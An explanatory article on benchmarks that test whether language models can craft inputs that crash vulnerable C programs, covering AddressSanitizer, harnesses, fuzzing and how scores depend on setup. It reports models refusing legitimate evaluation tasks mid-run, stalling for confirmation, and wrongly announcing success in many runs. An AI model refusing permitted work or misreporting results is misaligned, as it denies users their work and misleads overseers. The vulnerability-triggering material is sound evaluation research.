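# Testing whether language models can crash unseen C code: how to design a fair test and what it can show

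## What is a model asked to do when it is told to crash C code?

Researchers test whether language models can find the flaws that make software insecure. One common test uses programs written in C, the language behind much of the world's operating systems, web servers and media players. The researchers show the model some or all of the code of a C program that has a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker might be able to use. They ask the model for an input, such as a web request or an image file, that makes the program go wrong. Then they run the program on that input with a sanitizer, a set of checks built into the program that reports a fault if it detects one.

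*HonestCyberEval* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2024), from the UK's Alan Turing Institute, is a test of this kind. It uses a modified copy of Nginx, a popular web server, with 14 vulnerabilities that competition organisers had planted. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), from the University of California, Berkeley, uses 1,507 vulnerabilities that arose naturally in 188 projects.

### Memory errors

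A C program keeps its data at numbered addresses in memory, and a pointer is a variable that holds such an address. The program can request a block of memory, use it through a pointer, and later give it back ("free" it) for other parts of the program to use. The US National Security Agency's *Software Memory Safety* says that C and C++ give programmers a lot of freedom in managing memory but rely heavily on them to check each memory reference. If a programmer forgets a check, the program simply reads or writes the wrong bytes. Other languages do these checks automatically. MITRE's *CWE-120*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, says that Java and Perl are not subject to buffer overflows except where they call code written in another language.

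Four kinds of memory error recur in these tests:

- A buffer overflow occurs when a program puts more data into a stretch of memory, a buffer, than the buffer can hold.
- A use after free occurs when a program goes on using a block of memory that it has already given back.
- A double free occurs when a program gives back the same block twice.
- A null pointer dereference occurs when a program follows a pointer that should hold a valid address but holds the empty value, null.

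The damage depends on the bug. In a use after free, another part of the program may already be using the freed block, so writing through the old pointer can corrupt valid data (MITRE's *CWE-416*). A double free can corrupt the program's records of which memory is in use, and two later requests may then receive the same block (MITRE's *CWE-415*). Dereferencing a null pointer usually just crashes the program, and worse outcomes are rare (MITRE's *CWE-476*).

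Such errors are hard to spot by watching a program run, as an invented example shows. A program greets its users by name, and one of its functions copies the name, a byte at a time, into a space of ten bytes without checking its length. C marks the end of a piece of text with an extra zero byte, so a nine-letter name just fits, but a ten-letter name puts the zero one byte past the end. That byte may well be unused padding, in which case the greeting appears as usual. A name of several hundred letters would overwrite other data and probably crash the program. The mistake in the code is the same both times, but someone who only watched for crashes would catch it in one case and miss it in the other, depending on how the compiler laid out memory.

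### How AddressSanitizer makes the error visible

AddressSanitizer, or ASan, makes it much less a matter of luck whether a memory error crashes the program. *AddressSanitizer*, a 2012 paper by Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues at Google, describes its two parts. The compiler, which turns C code into a runnable program, inserts a check before the program reads or writes memory. A library replaces the standard functions that allocate and free memory.

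Both parts share a set of records called shadow memory, with one byte of record for every eight bytes of the program's own memory. A record of 0 means that the program may use all eight bytes. A record *k* between 1 and 7 means that it may use only the first *k*, and a negative record puts the whole group off limits. ASan also surrounds each object in memory with a forbidden zone, 32 bytes or more in the 2012 version. When the program reads or writes a few bytes in a group with a record *k* from 1 to 7, the inserted check stops it if

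$$(\text{address} \bmod 8) + \text{size} > k.$$

Suppose the ten-byte space for the name starts at an address divisible by eight. Its first eight bytes have the record 0. The next group holds the last two bytes of the space and six bytes of forbidden zone, so its record is 2. When the copying reaches the eleventh byte, which is at offset 2 in this group, the check computes 2 + 1 = 3. That exceeds the record of 2, so the program stops with a report. The ten-letter name, which did no harm before, now produces as clear a result as the long one.

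ASan also marks the whole block as forbidden when memory is freed. It holds the block in a quarantine for a while before anything else can use it, so it can catch any access during that time. ASan needs no special record to catch null pointer accesses, because ordinary systems keep no usable memory at the null address. The access fails in hardware, and ASan reports the failure as a "SEGV", short for segmentation violation.

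According to *AddressSanitizer*, the tool's documentation from the LLVM compiler project, the program prints an error message and exits at the first error, with an exit code that other software can read. The message gives the kind of error, whether the program was reading or writing, and how many bytes. It also lists the chain of function calls that led to the error and, for a use after free, where the program allocated and freed the block. ASan typically makes a program run at half speed, and LLVM does not intend it for software in everyday use, so the program in the test is a special build.

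ASan misses some errors, such as an overflow that skips over the forbidden zone into another valid block. A more basic limitation for model tests is that ASan checks only what the program actually does when it runs. As MITRE notes, someone still has to craft an input that reaches the faulty code, and the resulting report describes the error condition without identifying the original mistake. The two are a line apart in the greeting program, but in real software the mistake may be in a different file.

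Wang and colleagues chose memory errors partly because they make up more than 70% of high-severity vulnerabilities, according to industry figures from Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, and partly because sanitizers such as ASan make the result easy to check. This choice makes the test narrow. For example, ASan would not detect a flaw that lets the wrong person log in without misusing any memory.

### Harnesses and fuzzers

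A web server is hard to test as a whole because it waits for network connections, reads settings from files and does many jobs at once. Testers therefore write a harness, a small program that takes an input and feeds it directly to the part they want to test. LLVM's *libFuzzer*, the manual of a widely used testing tool, describes a standard form of harness, a function that receives a string of bytes and passes them to the code under test. For the greeting program, the harness would treat the bytes as a name and pass them to the copying function.

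The harness determines which parts of the software an input can reach and what form the input must take. Ristea and Mavroudis's Nginx test has three harnesses, one for web requests and two for email traffic. No web request that a model writes can reach a flaw in the email code.

Programmers mostly write harnesses for fuzzers, programs that look for faults by running software on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs. One fuzzer, LibFuzzer, starts from a few sample inputs, or from none, and makes random changes. If a changed input makes the program run code that no earlier input reached, LibFuzzer keeps that input and varies it further. When a sanitizer reports a fault, LibFuzzer stops and saves the input to disk.

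Keeping the partial successes makes the search much faster. The libFuzzer manual includes a toy program that fails only if its input begins with three particular characters. Random guessing would hit them about once in 17 million tries. In the manual's sample run, the fuzzer's first 1,700 tries included four inputs that each reached new code, and it went on to trigger the failure "pretty quickly". The oversized name would be even easier to find, since libFuzzer tries longer inputs as it runs.

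Real software is harder to crash. Wang and colleagues cite a median of 324 days before automated fuzzing reveals a vulnerability in the projects covered by OSS-Fuzz, a free Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source software. The service has still found more than 13,000 vulnerabilities since 2016, each with a saved input that triggers it, and every vulnerability in CyberGym comes from that collection. People who build model tests can also reuse the harnesses with almost no extra work. When given a single saved file, a libFuzzer harness runs that input without fuzzing, which is enough to test a model's answer.

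A model reads the code, works out what would go wrong, and proposes a handful of inputs. A fuzzer instead tries millions of inputs, each taking little compute, without any understanding of the program.

### One trial from start to finish

Under Ristea and Mavroudis's procedure, the tester would compile the greeting program with ASan and attach the harness. The model would receive the text of the harness, the source file that contains the flaw, and the kind of ASan report it should trigger, in this case a buffer overflow. It would not have to find that file itself.

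The model has to work out from the code that the harness passes its input bytes along as a name and that the copying function has room for only ten of them. It then answers with only an input. The testing software saves this input to disk, runs the harness on it and searches the output for the expected report. A nine-letter name produces only the greeting, so the attempt fails, while a longer name triggers the report and the attempt succeeds. No person judges the answer, and there is no partial credit.

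After a failed attempt, the testing software can return the harness's output to the model and prompt it to criticise its attempt, then to produce another input. Ristea and Mavroudis allowed five attempts in a row, because early runs had shown no benefit from more. They gave each model up to three such rounds per vulnerability and counted a success in any round as a success on that vulnerability.

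Other tests use the same basic setup but give the model different material. In CyberGym's main task, the model works as an agent, meaning surrounding software lets it run commands and act in several steps. It gets the program's entire source code and a written description of the flaw. It submits inputs through a script, receives the exit code and output, and refines its input.

The actual tasks involve far more code than the greeting program. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), a successor built from the same kind of material, reports a median of 1,811 files and about 613,000 lines of code per task. The known triggering inputs have a median length of 523 bytes, and the longest reach a megabyte. An input has to pass every check the program makes before it reaches the flaw. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that even a human expert needs about five hours to reproduce a known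 vulnerability from a public report.

A sanitizer report shows that an input triggered a fault, but a working attack requires much more. Papers in this area, including those by Ristea and Mavroudis and by Shi and colleagues, often loosely call triggering a fault "exploitation".

### What "unseen" and "zero-shot" mean

Ristea and Mavroudis call their vulnerabilities "unseen", meaning absent from the models' training data. The word can cover three different claims.

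In the strongest sense, "unseen" means that the model has never read the program. Nobody could claim this for Nginx, because its source code has been public for about twenty years. Any large language model has almost certainly read it, along with much discussion of how it works.

A familiar program can still contain an unseen vulnerability. Suppose the greeting program is well known and its published version checks the length of the name. A tester who deletes that check creates a flaw that exists nowhere else. The Nginx test uses "unseen" in this sense. The competition's organisers planted new flaws in old software, and Ristea and Mavroudis argue that the organisers published these flaws too recently for the models to have trained on them.

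Finally, the vulnerability may be public while the triggering input is unseen. Wang and colleagues point out that public vulnerability reports often describe a flaw without including an input that triggers it. Such a report identifies what is wrong with the program and roughly where, but the model still has to construct the input.

The distinction affects what we can conclude from a success. A model that has memorised a triggering input can pass without understanding the code. If the flaw was planted in Nginx, the model has to find it and build an input that triggers it, though years of text about Nginx presumably help with building the input. Success on software the model has never read would be better evidence that the skill carries over to code such as a company's private software.

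The term "zero-shot" also causes confusion, and Ristea and Mavroudis don't define it. In language model research, a "shot" is a worked example given to the model before it answers. Zero-shot means that the model sees no solved cases first and has had no training on the vulnerabilities in the test. It doesn't limit the number of attempts. In the Nginx test, a model could fail fourteen times, reading the harness's output after each failure within a round, and still score a zero-shot success on the fifteenth attempt.

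## How did the Nginx test work, and what did it find?

HonestCyberEval began as *Benchmarking OpenAI o1 in Cyber Security*, in which Ristea, Mavroudis and Hicks (2024) compared OpenAI's o1-preview, then a new model that spent longer reasoning before it answered, with o1-mini and the older GPT-4o. They later added models from other companies, changed the number of attempts and renamed the paper. The current version dates from August 2025.

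The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones have long since replaced them, so the scores don't show what a current model can do. The design is still worth knowing in detail because it involves most of the choices a tester has to make.

### A web server with flaws added for a competition

The modified Nginx comes from the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), which the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025 to encourage systems that find and fix vulnerabilities automatically. For the semifinal in August 2024, the organisers planted vulnerabilities in each of five widely used open-source projects: Nginx, the Linux kernel, the database SQLite3, and two Java projects, Jenkins and Apache Tika. DARPA (2024) received nearly 40 entries and ran them all on the same material. Together the entries found 22 different planted vulnerabilities and repaired 15 of them. They also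 found one bug in SQLite3 that nobody had planted.

Each entry had to work without help. To get credit for finding a flaw, it had to submit an input that triggered it, the harness to run that input with and the resulting sanitizer report. To get credit for a repair, it had to supply a patch that removed the flaw and left the program working, which the organisers checked with a suite of tests. It also had to identify the commit (the recorded change to the code) that introduced the flaw, according to *Direction for Detection* (2024), a survey from the same research group as HonestCyberEval. The organisers had rewritten Nginx's commit history for this purpose, which gave entrants less history to search and removed any hints in the commit messages.

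After the semifinal, the organisers published the Nginx project with its solutions. For each vulnerability, the release contains an explanation in plain language, a number from MITRE's catalogue of weaknesses, the expected sanitizer report, the right harness, a triggering input and a patch. Ristea and colleagues could build their test from it with little extra work, but the makers of later models could also collect the published answers as training data.

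### The fourteen planted vulnerabilities

All 14 vulnerabilities are memory errors that AddressSanitizer (ASan) can detect. The table sorts them by the expected ASan report and by the kind of traffic the harness accepts.

| Expected ASan report | Web requests | Fetching email | Sending email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overflow of a heap buffer | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Invalid memory access (SEGV) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
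| Use after free | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Double free | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Overflow of a global buffer | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The heap is memory that a program requests while it runs, and a global buffer exists for the whole run. Eleven of the 14 vulnerabilities use the web harness, so the test mostly involves web requests. The other three require the model to write correct email commands in POP3 or IMAP, which fetch mail, or SMTP, which sends it.

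The name of a report doesn't always reveal the programmer's mistake. Two of the three SEGV cases are null pointer dereferences. The third is a write past the end of a buffer, which presumably lands on an address with no usable memory, so the hardware stops the program. The hint gives the model the expected report but not the type of mistake, so in the third case it could easily lead the model to look for a null pointer.

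The organisers also rated three of the vulnerabilities as easy, two as medium and four as hard. They did not rate the other five.

### What the model received

As in the greeting example, each task started with the harness, the faulty code (here as complete files) and the name of the expected ASan report. Ristea and colleagues used the organisers' patches to identify which files to include, since a patch has to change the file that contains the flaw. They did not pass on the organisers' explanation.

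This task is much smaller than the one in the competition, where entrants had to search a whole web server and choose a harness. A model in HonestCyberEval skips both steps and only has to work out from the code which input will cause a crash.

Whole files are nevertheless more realistic than the material in many earlier tests. In much research on automatic detection, a model is given a single function and has to judge whether it is vulnerable. *Direction for Detection* cites an expert review of collections of such functions, which found that the answer overwhelmingly depends on code outside the function, most often on the values that other code passes in or on what other functions do. The harness and the complete files supply a good part of this context. They leave out the rest of Nginx, though a model could fill in some of it from what it learned in training.

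Before each task, the testers patched the other 13 planted vulnerabilities so that a different flaw in the same file would not sidetrack the model. The patches also prevent a scoring error. Six of the vulnerabilities produce the same heap overflow report, so on an unpatched server an input that triggers one could be counted as a success on another.

### Attempts, self-criticism and rounds

After a failed attempt, the model writes a critique of that attempt and receives it as feedback before writing a new input. Noah Shinn and colleagues developed this procedure, called reflexion, for language models in general.

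The scaffold does not let the model open other files, run the server itself or pause the program to inspect its memory. The model's only information about how the program behaves is the text that the harness prints after each attempt. Its self-criticism is therefore most useful when that text is informative, for instance when it shows that the server rejected a request as malformed. When the server handles the request normally, the text adds little to the code the model has already read.

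For each vulnerability, the testing software allows up to three rounds of five attempts and stops as soon as one input works. The total across the 14 vulnerabilities can therefore range from 14 attempts, if every first attempt works, to 210, if none work.

Repeated rounds make sense because a language model can give different answers to the same question. In the first version of the test, Ristea and colleagues set every model's "temperature", which controls how much its answers vary, to 0.7. They described this as a balance between varied and repeatable output.

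Some models return an answer in a fixed structure on request, which makes the input easy for the software to extract. Others wrap it in explanations, so the testers wrote a separate program to pick the input out of the text. Without this program, a model could have failed just for adding an explanation. The o1 models never caused this problem because they kept the input separate from any comment.

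The code that Ristea and colleagues released in February 2025 runs five rounds of five attempts by default, which gives a model up to 25 attempts at each vulnerability. The scores in the paper come from at most 15 attempts, so anyone who repeats the test should check the settings first. The code also allows a second model to write the criticism, so a cheap model could attempt the task with a stronger one as its critic.

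### Scores and costs

OpenAI's o1-preview did best in the current version, solving 13 of the 14 vulnerabilities for about $106 for the full run. OpenAI's smaller o3-mini solved 10 for about $8, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet also solved 10. GPT-4.5, a large OpenAI model, solved 7 for about $327, and o1-mini solved only one.

Each vulnerability solved cost about 80 cents with o3-mini, $8 with o1-preview and $47 with GPT-4.5. Someone who wanted as many triggering inputs as possible would have chosen o1-preview, while someone with thousands of files to check would have started with o3-mini and used o1-preview only on what remained. These figures exclude the search for the right file, which the organisers' patches had made unnecessary. In real software, that search could easily be the larger expense.

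The cost of a run depends on how often the model fails as well as on its price. Providers charge by the token, a short piece of text, and the testers sent every model the complete harness and files. Each failure adds more tokens, for a criticism and another attempt. In the first version of the test, GPT-4o cost about $75 to run and o1-preview cost $31, even though GPT-4o was cheaper per token. GPT-4o needed 93 attempts over the 14 vulnerabilities, compared with 46 for o1-preview. Ristea and colleagues suggest that testers could save money by sending only the relevant parts of each file, though someone would then have to decide which parts are relevant.

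In the first version, o1-preview got better results than GPT-4o but took longer per attempt. It spent an average of 89 seconds on each input and about as long on each criticism, while GPT-4o averaged 18 seconds for an input and 13 for a criticism. Even at o1-preview's pace, a round of five attempts would take only about 15 minutes.

The text of the current version gives a success rate of 64.29% for o1, the finished model that followed o1-preview. That is 9 of 14 vulnerabilities, four fewer than the preview. However, the table of results for each vulnerability has 11 rows, none of them for o1, so a reader can't find out which vulnerabilities it missed, how many attempts it made or what its run cost. Those details would have helped to show whether the finished model was worse at the task, more reluctant to do it or just unlucky on a small set.

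The paper has other similar errors. It gives the number of models as eleven but lists twelve, and the caption under its chart of success rates repeats figures from an earlier version. The conclusion dates Claude 3.7 Sonnet to June 2024, which is the date of its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. None of these errors affects the totals in the table, which are the figures to rely on.

### Which vulnerabilities caused trouble

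The organisers' difficulty ratings poorly predicted which vulnerabilities the models could trigger. In the first version of the test, where each model had a single round of up to eight attempts, o1-preview triggered all four vulnerabilities rated hard, including a use-after-free in the code for sending email, which it triggered on its first attempt. It failed on one vulnerability rated easy, one rated medium and one with no rating.

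GPT-4o's results were just as uneven. It solved only three vulnerabilities, but one was a hard use-after-free in the web code, which it solved in one attempt.

A likely reason is that the organisers rated a different task. Their entrants had to find the flaw among all of Nginx's code and then repair it, and either step could make a vulnerability hard. The model is given the right file, which removes most of the search, and it does not have to repair anything. It still has to reason from the code to an input, and that reasoning may be short for a well-hidden flaw and long for an obvious one. With nine rated vulnerabilities this is only a guess, but it suggests that testers should not carry difficulty ratings over from one task to another.

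o1-preview solved all three email vulnerabilities at the first attempt, and its three failures were all in web code. Both of o1-mini's successes in that version were email vulnerabilities too. These results are better than one might expect, because public text covers the web far more than the commands that mail programs exchange. Unfamiliar input formats evidently didn't hinder these models much, although three cases are too few to show that the email code was easier.

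In the first version, o1-preview solved every vulnerability that GPT-4o or o1-mini solved. On this set, combining all three models would therefore have solved no more vulnerabilities than using o1-preview alone.

### Near misses and refusals

Some failed attempts came close. On one vulnerability, o1-preview worked out which part of a web request the server mishandled and used that part in its input, but left out the unusual option needed to trigger the flaw. GPT-4o did not find the right part of the request.

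On another vulnerability, GPT-4o wrote an input with a value long enough to overflow the buffer, but put it in the wrong type of request. The server handled that type with different code, so the input never reached the flaw. According to Ristea and colleagues, changing only the request type would have been enough. On the same vulnerability, o1-preview chose the right type and succeeded on its first attempt.

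Both inputs score zero, the same as a blank answer. Ristea and colleagues argue that such near misses are still useful because they can direct a developer or a fuzzer towards the faulty code. This is especially plausible for fuzzers, since a request one detail away from triggering a fault would be a good sample to start from. But the researchers did not test this by running a fuzzer on the failed inputs, and they do not report how many failures came this close.

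The testers could recognise a near miss because they had the organisers' solution to compare it with. A developer who asks a model about new code has no such solution, and sees only that the input triggers no fault. The input may be one detail away from working, or the model may have misread the code entirely. The developer would have to study the code to tell which, and that is most of the work the model was supposed to save.

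A model can also fail by refusing the task. Ristea and colleagues worded their instructions to make a model less likely to treat the task as malicious. In the first version, o1-preview still refused to help on one of the three vulnerabilities it failed. It refused only in later attempts, so the researchers suspected that the model's own criticism of its earlier input had triggered the refusal. The testing software counted each refusal as a failed attempt and did not allow a replacement.

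A score in this test therefore reflects both a model's ability to crash the code and its willingness to try. Refusals should count when measuring what the model does for an ordinary user, but counting them underestimates the damage it could do for someone who has bypassed its safeguards.

### Why Ristea and colleagues chose Nginx

Ristea and colleagues give several reasons for choosing this project. The competition had already narrowed it to a manageable task, but the software kept the size and complexity of a real web server. The organisers had supplied a clear test of success for each vulnerability, along with the harnesses and other software needed to apply it. They had also published the project so recently that the models were very unlikely to have trained on it.

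HonestCyberEval's claim to be a fair zero-shot test depends mainly on the last reason. The paper contrasts its test with Cybench, another collection of security tasks for language models, whose makers could not rule out that a model had read published solutions to the same or similar tasks. How well the recent date protects HonestCyberEval from this problem depends on when each model's training ended, and it gives less assurance for the later models than for the three in the first version.

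The name "HonestCyberEval" reflects a second claim. In the description of their code, Ristea and colleagues call the evaluation honest because it uses a real security task, while others use proxies, which are easier tasks that stand in for the real one. A typical proxy is asking whether a given function is vulnerable. If half the functions are vulnerable, a model can get half the answers right by guessing. The answer key may also be wrong. *Direction for Detection* reports that Croft, Babar and Kholoosi manually checked three widely used collections of labelled code and found that 20%, 45% and 71% of the labels they examined were incorrect.

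A triggering input avoids both problems. Guessing almost never produces one, and the fault in the running program shows that the vulnerability is there. The released code also includes two proxy tasks. In one, the model picks the vulnerability from a list, and in the other it tells vulnerable code from its repaired version. The paper's scores come from the triggering task.

The description overstates the task by calling it "end-to-end". A complete search for a vulnerability starts with a large body of code and no knowledge of whether it contains a flaw or where. In this test, the model is given both facts at the start. The remaining work can fairly be called "real", since people who look for vulnerabilities do have to build inputs that trigger a flaw, but it is one step of several.

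The choice of Nginx may also have raised the scores. Wheeler (2024) reported in *AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) semi-final results from DEF CON 32 (2024)*, a message to a security mailing list, that the competition's entries found and fixed many of the vulnerabilities planted in Nginx but only a few in most of the other projects. The entries also struggled with the Linux kernel, which did not surprise Wheeler because the kernel is much larger than most software. Size would matter less to a model that receives the right files, but the kernel's code might still be harder to follow from the harness to the flaw.

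Ristea and colleagues say the obvious way to extend their test is to include the other AIxCC projects. One obstacle is that their test software handles inputs as text. This works for web requests and email commands, but the software did not yet support projects whose harnesses take raw bytes.

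## How much do information, tools and attempts change the score?

OpenAI's o1-preview triggered 13 of the 14 vulnerabilities (93%) in the modified Nginx. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released seven months later, triggered 3.5% of the vulnerabilities in CyberGym when it had only the source code. This gap doesn't show that OpenAI's models got worse, because the two research teams used different software, gave the models different material and tools, and counted attempts differently. Test conditions can affect a score as much as the choice of model does.

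### CyberGym's four levels of information

Wang and colleagues deliberately varied one of these conditions. Each CyberGym task starts from a fault that OSS-Fuzz found and the project's developers later repaired. OSS-Fuzz records narrow the repair down to one day's changes, so the researchers ran the saved triggering input on versions from that day to find the first change that stopped it from causing a fault. This gave them the code just before and just after the repair, the repair itself and an input known to trigger the fault.

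They also needed a description of the flaw. Developers usually leave a short note with each change, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite that note as a description that leaves out how to fix the problem. The median length is 24 words, and the descriptions typically give the flaw's type, cause and rough location.

With these materials, the researchers can set the same task at four levels:

- At level 0, the agent gets the project's source code from before the repair and no description.
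- At level 1, the main task, it also gets the description.
- At level 2, it also gets the crash trace, which lists the functions, files and line numbers that led to the fault when the researchers ran the known input.
- At level 3, it also gets the repair and the repaired source code.

Each level resembles a real situation. Someone who searches a program for unknown flaws is at level 0, and someone who reads a public vulnerability report that includes no triggering input is at level 1. If the report also gives the flaw's exact location, the reader is at level 2. An attacker is at level 3 just after a software maker publishes a repair, because the repair reveals the flaw and many users have not installed it yet.

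Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 at all four levels. It scored 3.5% at level 0 and much higher with the description. The crash trace and the repair raised its score further.

The 3.5% at level 0 measures how often GPT-4.1 triggered one particular flaw, which is a stricter test than finding any flaw. An input counts only if it causes a fault before the repair and none after it, so an agent that finds a different flaw in the same program gets no credit. GPT-4.1 hit slightly more of these other flaws at level 0, presumably because it had no description to direct it towards the intended one.

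More information did not always make the agent more efficient. GPT-4.1 averaged 30 file searches and listings per task at level 1 and 22 at level 2, when it had a crash trace to guide it. At level 3 the average rose to 27, and about 10 of those failed, the most at any level. The second copy of the source code may have contributed to this. The agent also gave up early or wrongly announced success in 30% of runs at level 1 and still did so in 26% at level 3.

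Two of the researchers checked 150 descriptions that had passed their automatic filter and found that six lacked the details needed to locate the flaw. On a task with such a description, an agent at level 1 has little advantage over one at level 0.

Newer models do far better with little information. *CyberBench* (2026), from the model-testing company Vals AI, builds on CyberGym's method with more recent vulnerabilities. In 60 of its tasks, the agent must trigger a vulnerability given the source code and the compiled program but no description, much as at level 0. The other 56 ask for repairs. Wonder, the leading model in November 2026, scored 80% overall, so it must have triggered at least about 60% of the vulnerabilities in the first group, even if it got every repair right.

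### Where the Nginx test falls on this scale

HonestCyberEval does not match any of the four levels, because it gives the model more help with location and less with everything else.

| Test | Code the model receives | Description of the flaw | Crash trace | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, level 0 | Whole project | No | No | No |
| CyberGym, level 1 | Whole project | Yes | No | No |
| CyberGym, level 2 | Whole project | Yes | Yes | No |
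| CyberGym, level 3 | Whole project, before and after repair | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| HonestCyberEval | Harness and faulty files | Expected error only | No | No |

Nginx has about 170,000 lines of code, by Wang and colleagues' count. The models in the Nginx test received the faulty files, so they skipped most of the search, the part GPT-4.1 could hardly manage at level 0.

The comparison with level 1 is less clear, because level 1 may be the easier condition for some tasks. A CyberGym description sometimes names the faulty function, which an agent can then find with one search command. The description also gives the cause of the flaw, which a model in the Nginx test has to work out for itself.

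If o1-preview had been given the entire Nginx codebase, it would presumably have triggered far fewer than 13 vulnerabilities, but nobody can calculate how many from this test.

### What an agent can do with tools

One of GPT-4.1's successes in CyberGym shows why tools matter. The description named the faulty function, so the agent searched the source code for it and read it. The agent found a sample file in the right format among the project's tests, installed a missing program to inspect the sample byte by byte, and built its own input. The first version caused no fault. The agent made a small change, submitted the file again and got an AddressSanitizer report.

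Models in the Nginx test had none of these tools and had to type out their whole input as text. This may be why Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to trigger one of the vulnerabilities, which needs a very long input. The model aimed at the right part of the server but never wrote enough text. The instructions may also have contributed, since Ristea and Mavroudis asked every model to keep its input from getting too long, but o1-preview triggered the flaw under the same instructions.

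An agent can avoid this problem by writing scripts, but in about a fifth of its CyberGym runs, GPT-4.1 typed out a long input character by character when one line of script would have produced it. These answers often exceeded the limit on reply length, which caused errors. Some of its failures therefore came from typing out long inputs under the scaffold's reply limit, and had little to do with its understanding of the code.

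Wang and colleagues also ran GPT-4.1 in four different scaffolds. Two, OpenHands and OpenAI's Codex, are for general programming. The other two, EnIGMA and the agent from Cybench, come from research on hacking competitions. The four had similar scores but solved different tasks, and together they solved 18.4%. In the first version of the paper, no single combination of scaffold and model solved more than 11.9%.

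Using four scaffolds means four attempts at every task, and repeated attempts raise a score even when nothing else changes. The gain should therefore be compared with the gain from running a single scaffold four times. Without that comparison, we can't say how much of it came from the scaffolds having complementary strengths.

OpenAI's o4-mini tended to stop and ask the user for confirmation. Nobody was there to reply, so the run counted as a failure, though in ordinary use a person would have told it to continue. A scaffold that replied automatically might well have raised the model's score without improving its understanding of C.

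### Reasoning effort

Many recent models have a setting for how much they reason before they answer. On a sample of 300 CyberGym tasks, GPT-5 solved 7.7% with minimal reasoning and 22.0% with high reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 17.9% of CyberGym without extended reasoning, the best result of any model tested that way. A tester could therefore put Claude far ahead of GPT-5, or GPT-5 slightly ahead of Claude, by choosing GPT-5's reasoning setting.

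Extended reasoning helped Claude Sonnet 4 only slightly, but the two models did not reason under the same conditions. Wang and colleagues gave Claude a reasoning budget of only 2,048 tokens. They also had to turn off its standard tool calling for this comparison, because it did extended reasoning only in response to user messages. These conditions may partly explain the small gain.

The same issue affects the Nginx results. Ristea and Mavroudis set o1 and o3-mini to high reasoning effort and gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a budget of 4,096 tokens. At a lower setting, o3-mini may not solve ten vulnerabilities again.

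Limits on money and time matter too. CyberGym's agents could take up to 100 steps per task, and Wang and colleagues chose settings to keep the cost at about $2. Most successes came between steps 20 and 80, while nearly half of all runs ended near the limit without success. They conclude that 100 steps are enough for most of the tasks an agent can solve. This is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it because no agent could continue past step 100.

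### The same models across three versions of one paper

The HonestCyberEval paper shows what happens when testers change several conditions at once. Its three versions use the same 14 vulnerabilities, and several models appear in both the current version and an earlier one.

| Model | Solved in earlier versions | Solved in current version |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 11 | 13 |
| GPT-4o | 3 | 5 |
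| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 2 | 7 |
| o1-mini | 2 | 1 |

The Claude model more than tripled its score, although it was the same model with the same flaws to trigger.

The percentages also appear to be calculated from the wrong total. The leftover caption in the current version gives nearly 65% for o1-preview and between 11.76% and 17.65% for several other models. These figures correspond to 11, 2 and 3 successes out of 17. The vulnerabilities are numbered up to 17, but three numbers are unused, so there are only 14. Out of 14, the percentages would be 79%, 14% and 21%.

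The testers changed at least two things between the earlier versions and the current one. They moved the test to Inspect, a UK AI Security Institute framework for testing language models, and raised the maximum number of attempts from 8 to 15.

With the move to Inspect, most models also began submitting the input by calling the harness as a tool, which avoids the trouble Ristea and Mavroudis first had extracting the input from the models' text. If the old software sometimes extracted the wrong text, Claude may have written working inputs in the earlier test that never reached Nginx intact.

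This can't explain the improvement in o1-preview, which could not call tools and answered in ordinary text both times. It may have gained from the extra attempts or from starting afresh each round. According to the current version, o1-preview refused some tasks and later solved them, so a second or third round may have let it solve a vulnerability that it had refused to work on earlier. Luck may also have helped, since o1-mini solved one vulnerability fewer than before despite having nearly twice as many attempts.

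GPT-4o's costs suggest that the two setups differed in more than the number of attempts. In the first version, its 93 attempts cost about $75, or 81 cents each. In the current version, it made at least 140 attempts (135 on the nine vulnerabilities it failed on and at least five for its successes) for about $40, or less than 30 cents each. A likely reason is that the testers now start a new conversation after five attempts. A model has to process the whole conversation again each time it answers, so shorter conversations cost less. They also contain fewer of the model's own failed ideas, which could affect its score.

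The scores did rise, but we can't tell how much of the increase came from the new software, the extra attempts or chance. To separate these causes, someone would have to change one condition at a time, for example by running the new software with only eight attempts. Ristea and Mavroudis report no such run.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

We can at least work out how much the extra attempts could have contributed. Suppose that each attempt at a vulnerability has the same probability *p* of success and that the attempts are independent, so that one failure has no effect on the next attempt. The probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is

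$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, eight attempts give a 57% chance of at least one success and 15 give 79%. Over 14 such vulnerabilities, the expected score rises from about 8 to about 11 with no change in the model.

This example is close to the case in which extra attempts help most. Going from eight attempts to 15 raises the probability of success by at most 23 percentage points, when *p* is about 9%. If *p* is 1%, the probability rises only from 8% to 14%, and if *p* is 50%, at least one of the first eight attempts is nearly certain to succeed. Over 14 vulnerabilities, the extra attempts could therefore add at most 3.2 successes on average, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained five. Under these simple assumptions, a gain that large required either good luck or help from the other changes.

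In the Nginx test, each attempt within a round builds on feedback from the last, so the attempts are not independent. The feedback can lead the model to a working input, but a model that has misread the code may spend all five attempts on variations of the same wrong idea. The rounds are closer to independent, since each one starts afresh.

Vulnerabilities also differ in difficulty, which matters even if every attempt is independent. Suppose a model has a 20% chance per attempt on half the vulnerabilities and no chance on the other half. Its average is still 10%, but it would now solve 42% of the vulnerabilities with eight attempts at each and 48% with 15. The extra attempts add only six or seven points because the model has no chance on most of the vulnerabilities that remain.

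Results for a later model show both effects at a larger scale. Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 28.9% of CyberGym with one trial per task and a $2 limit, and 66.7% with 30 trials and no such limit. If every trial had a 28.9% chance of success on every task, 30 trials would have solved practically all of them. A third remained unsolved, so the tasks must vary a great deal in difficulty.

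The 30 trials cost about $45 per task, or $1.50 per trial. This average is below the old limit, so most of the gain probably came from repeated trials rather than longer runs.

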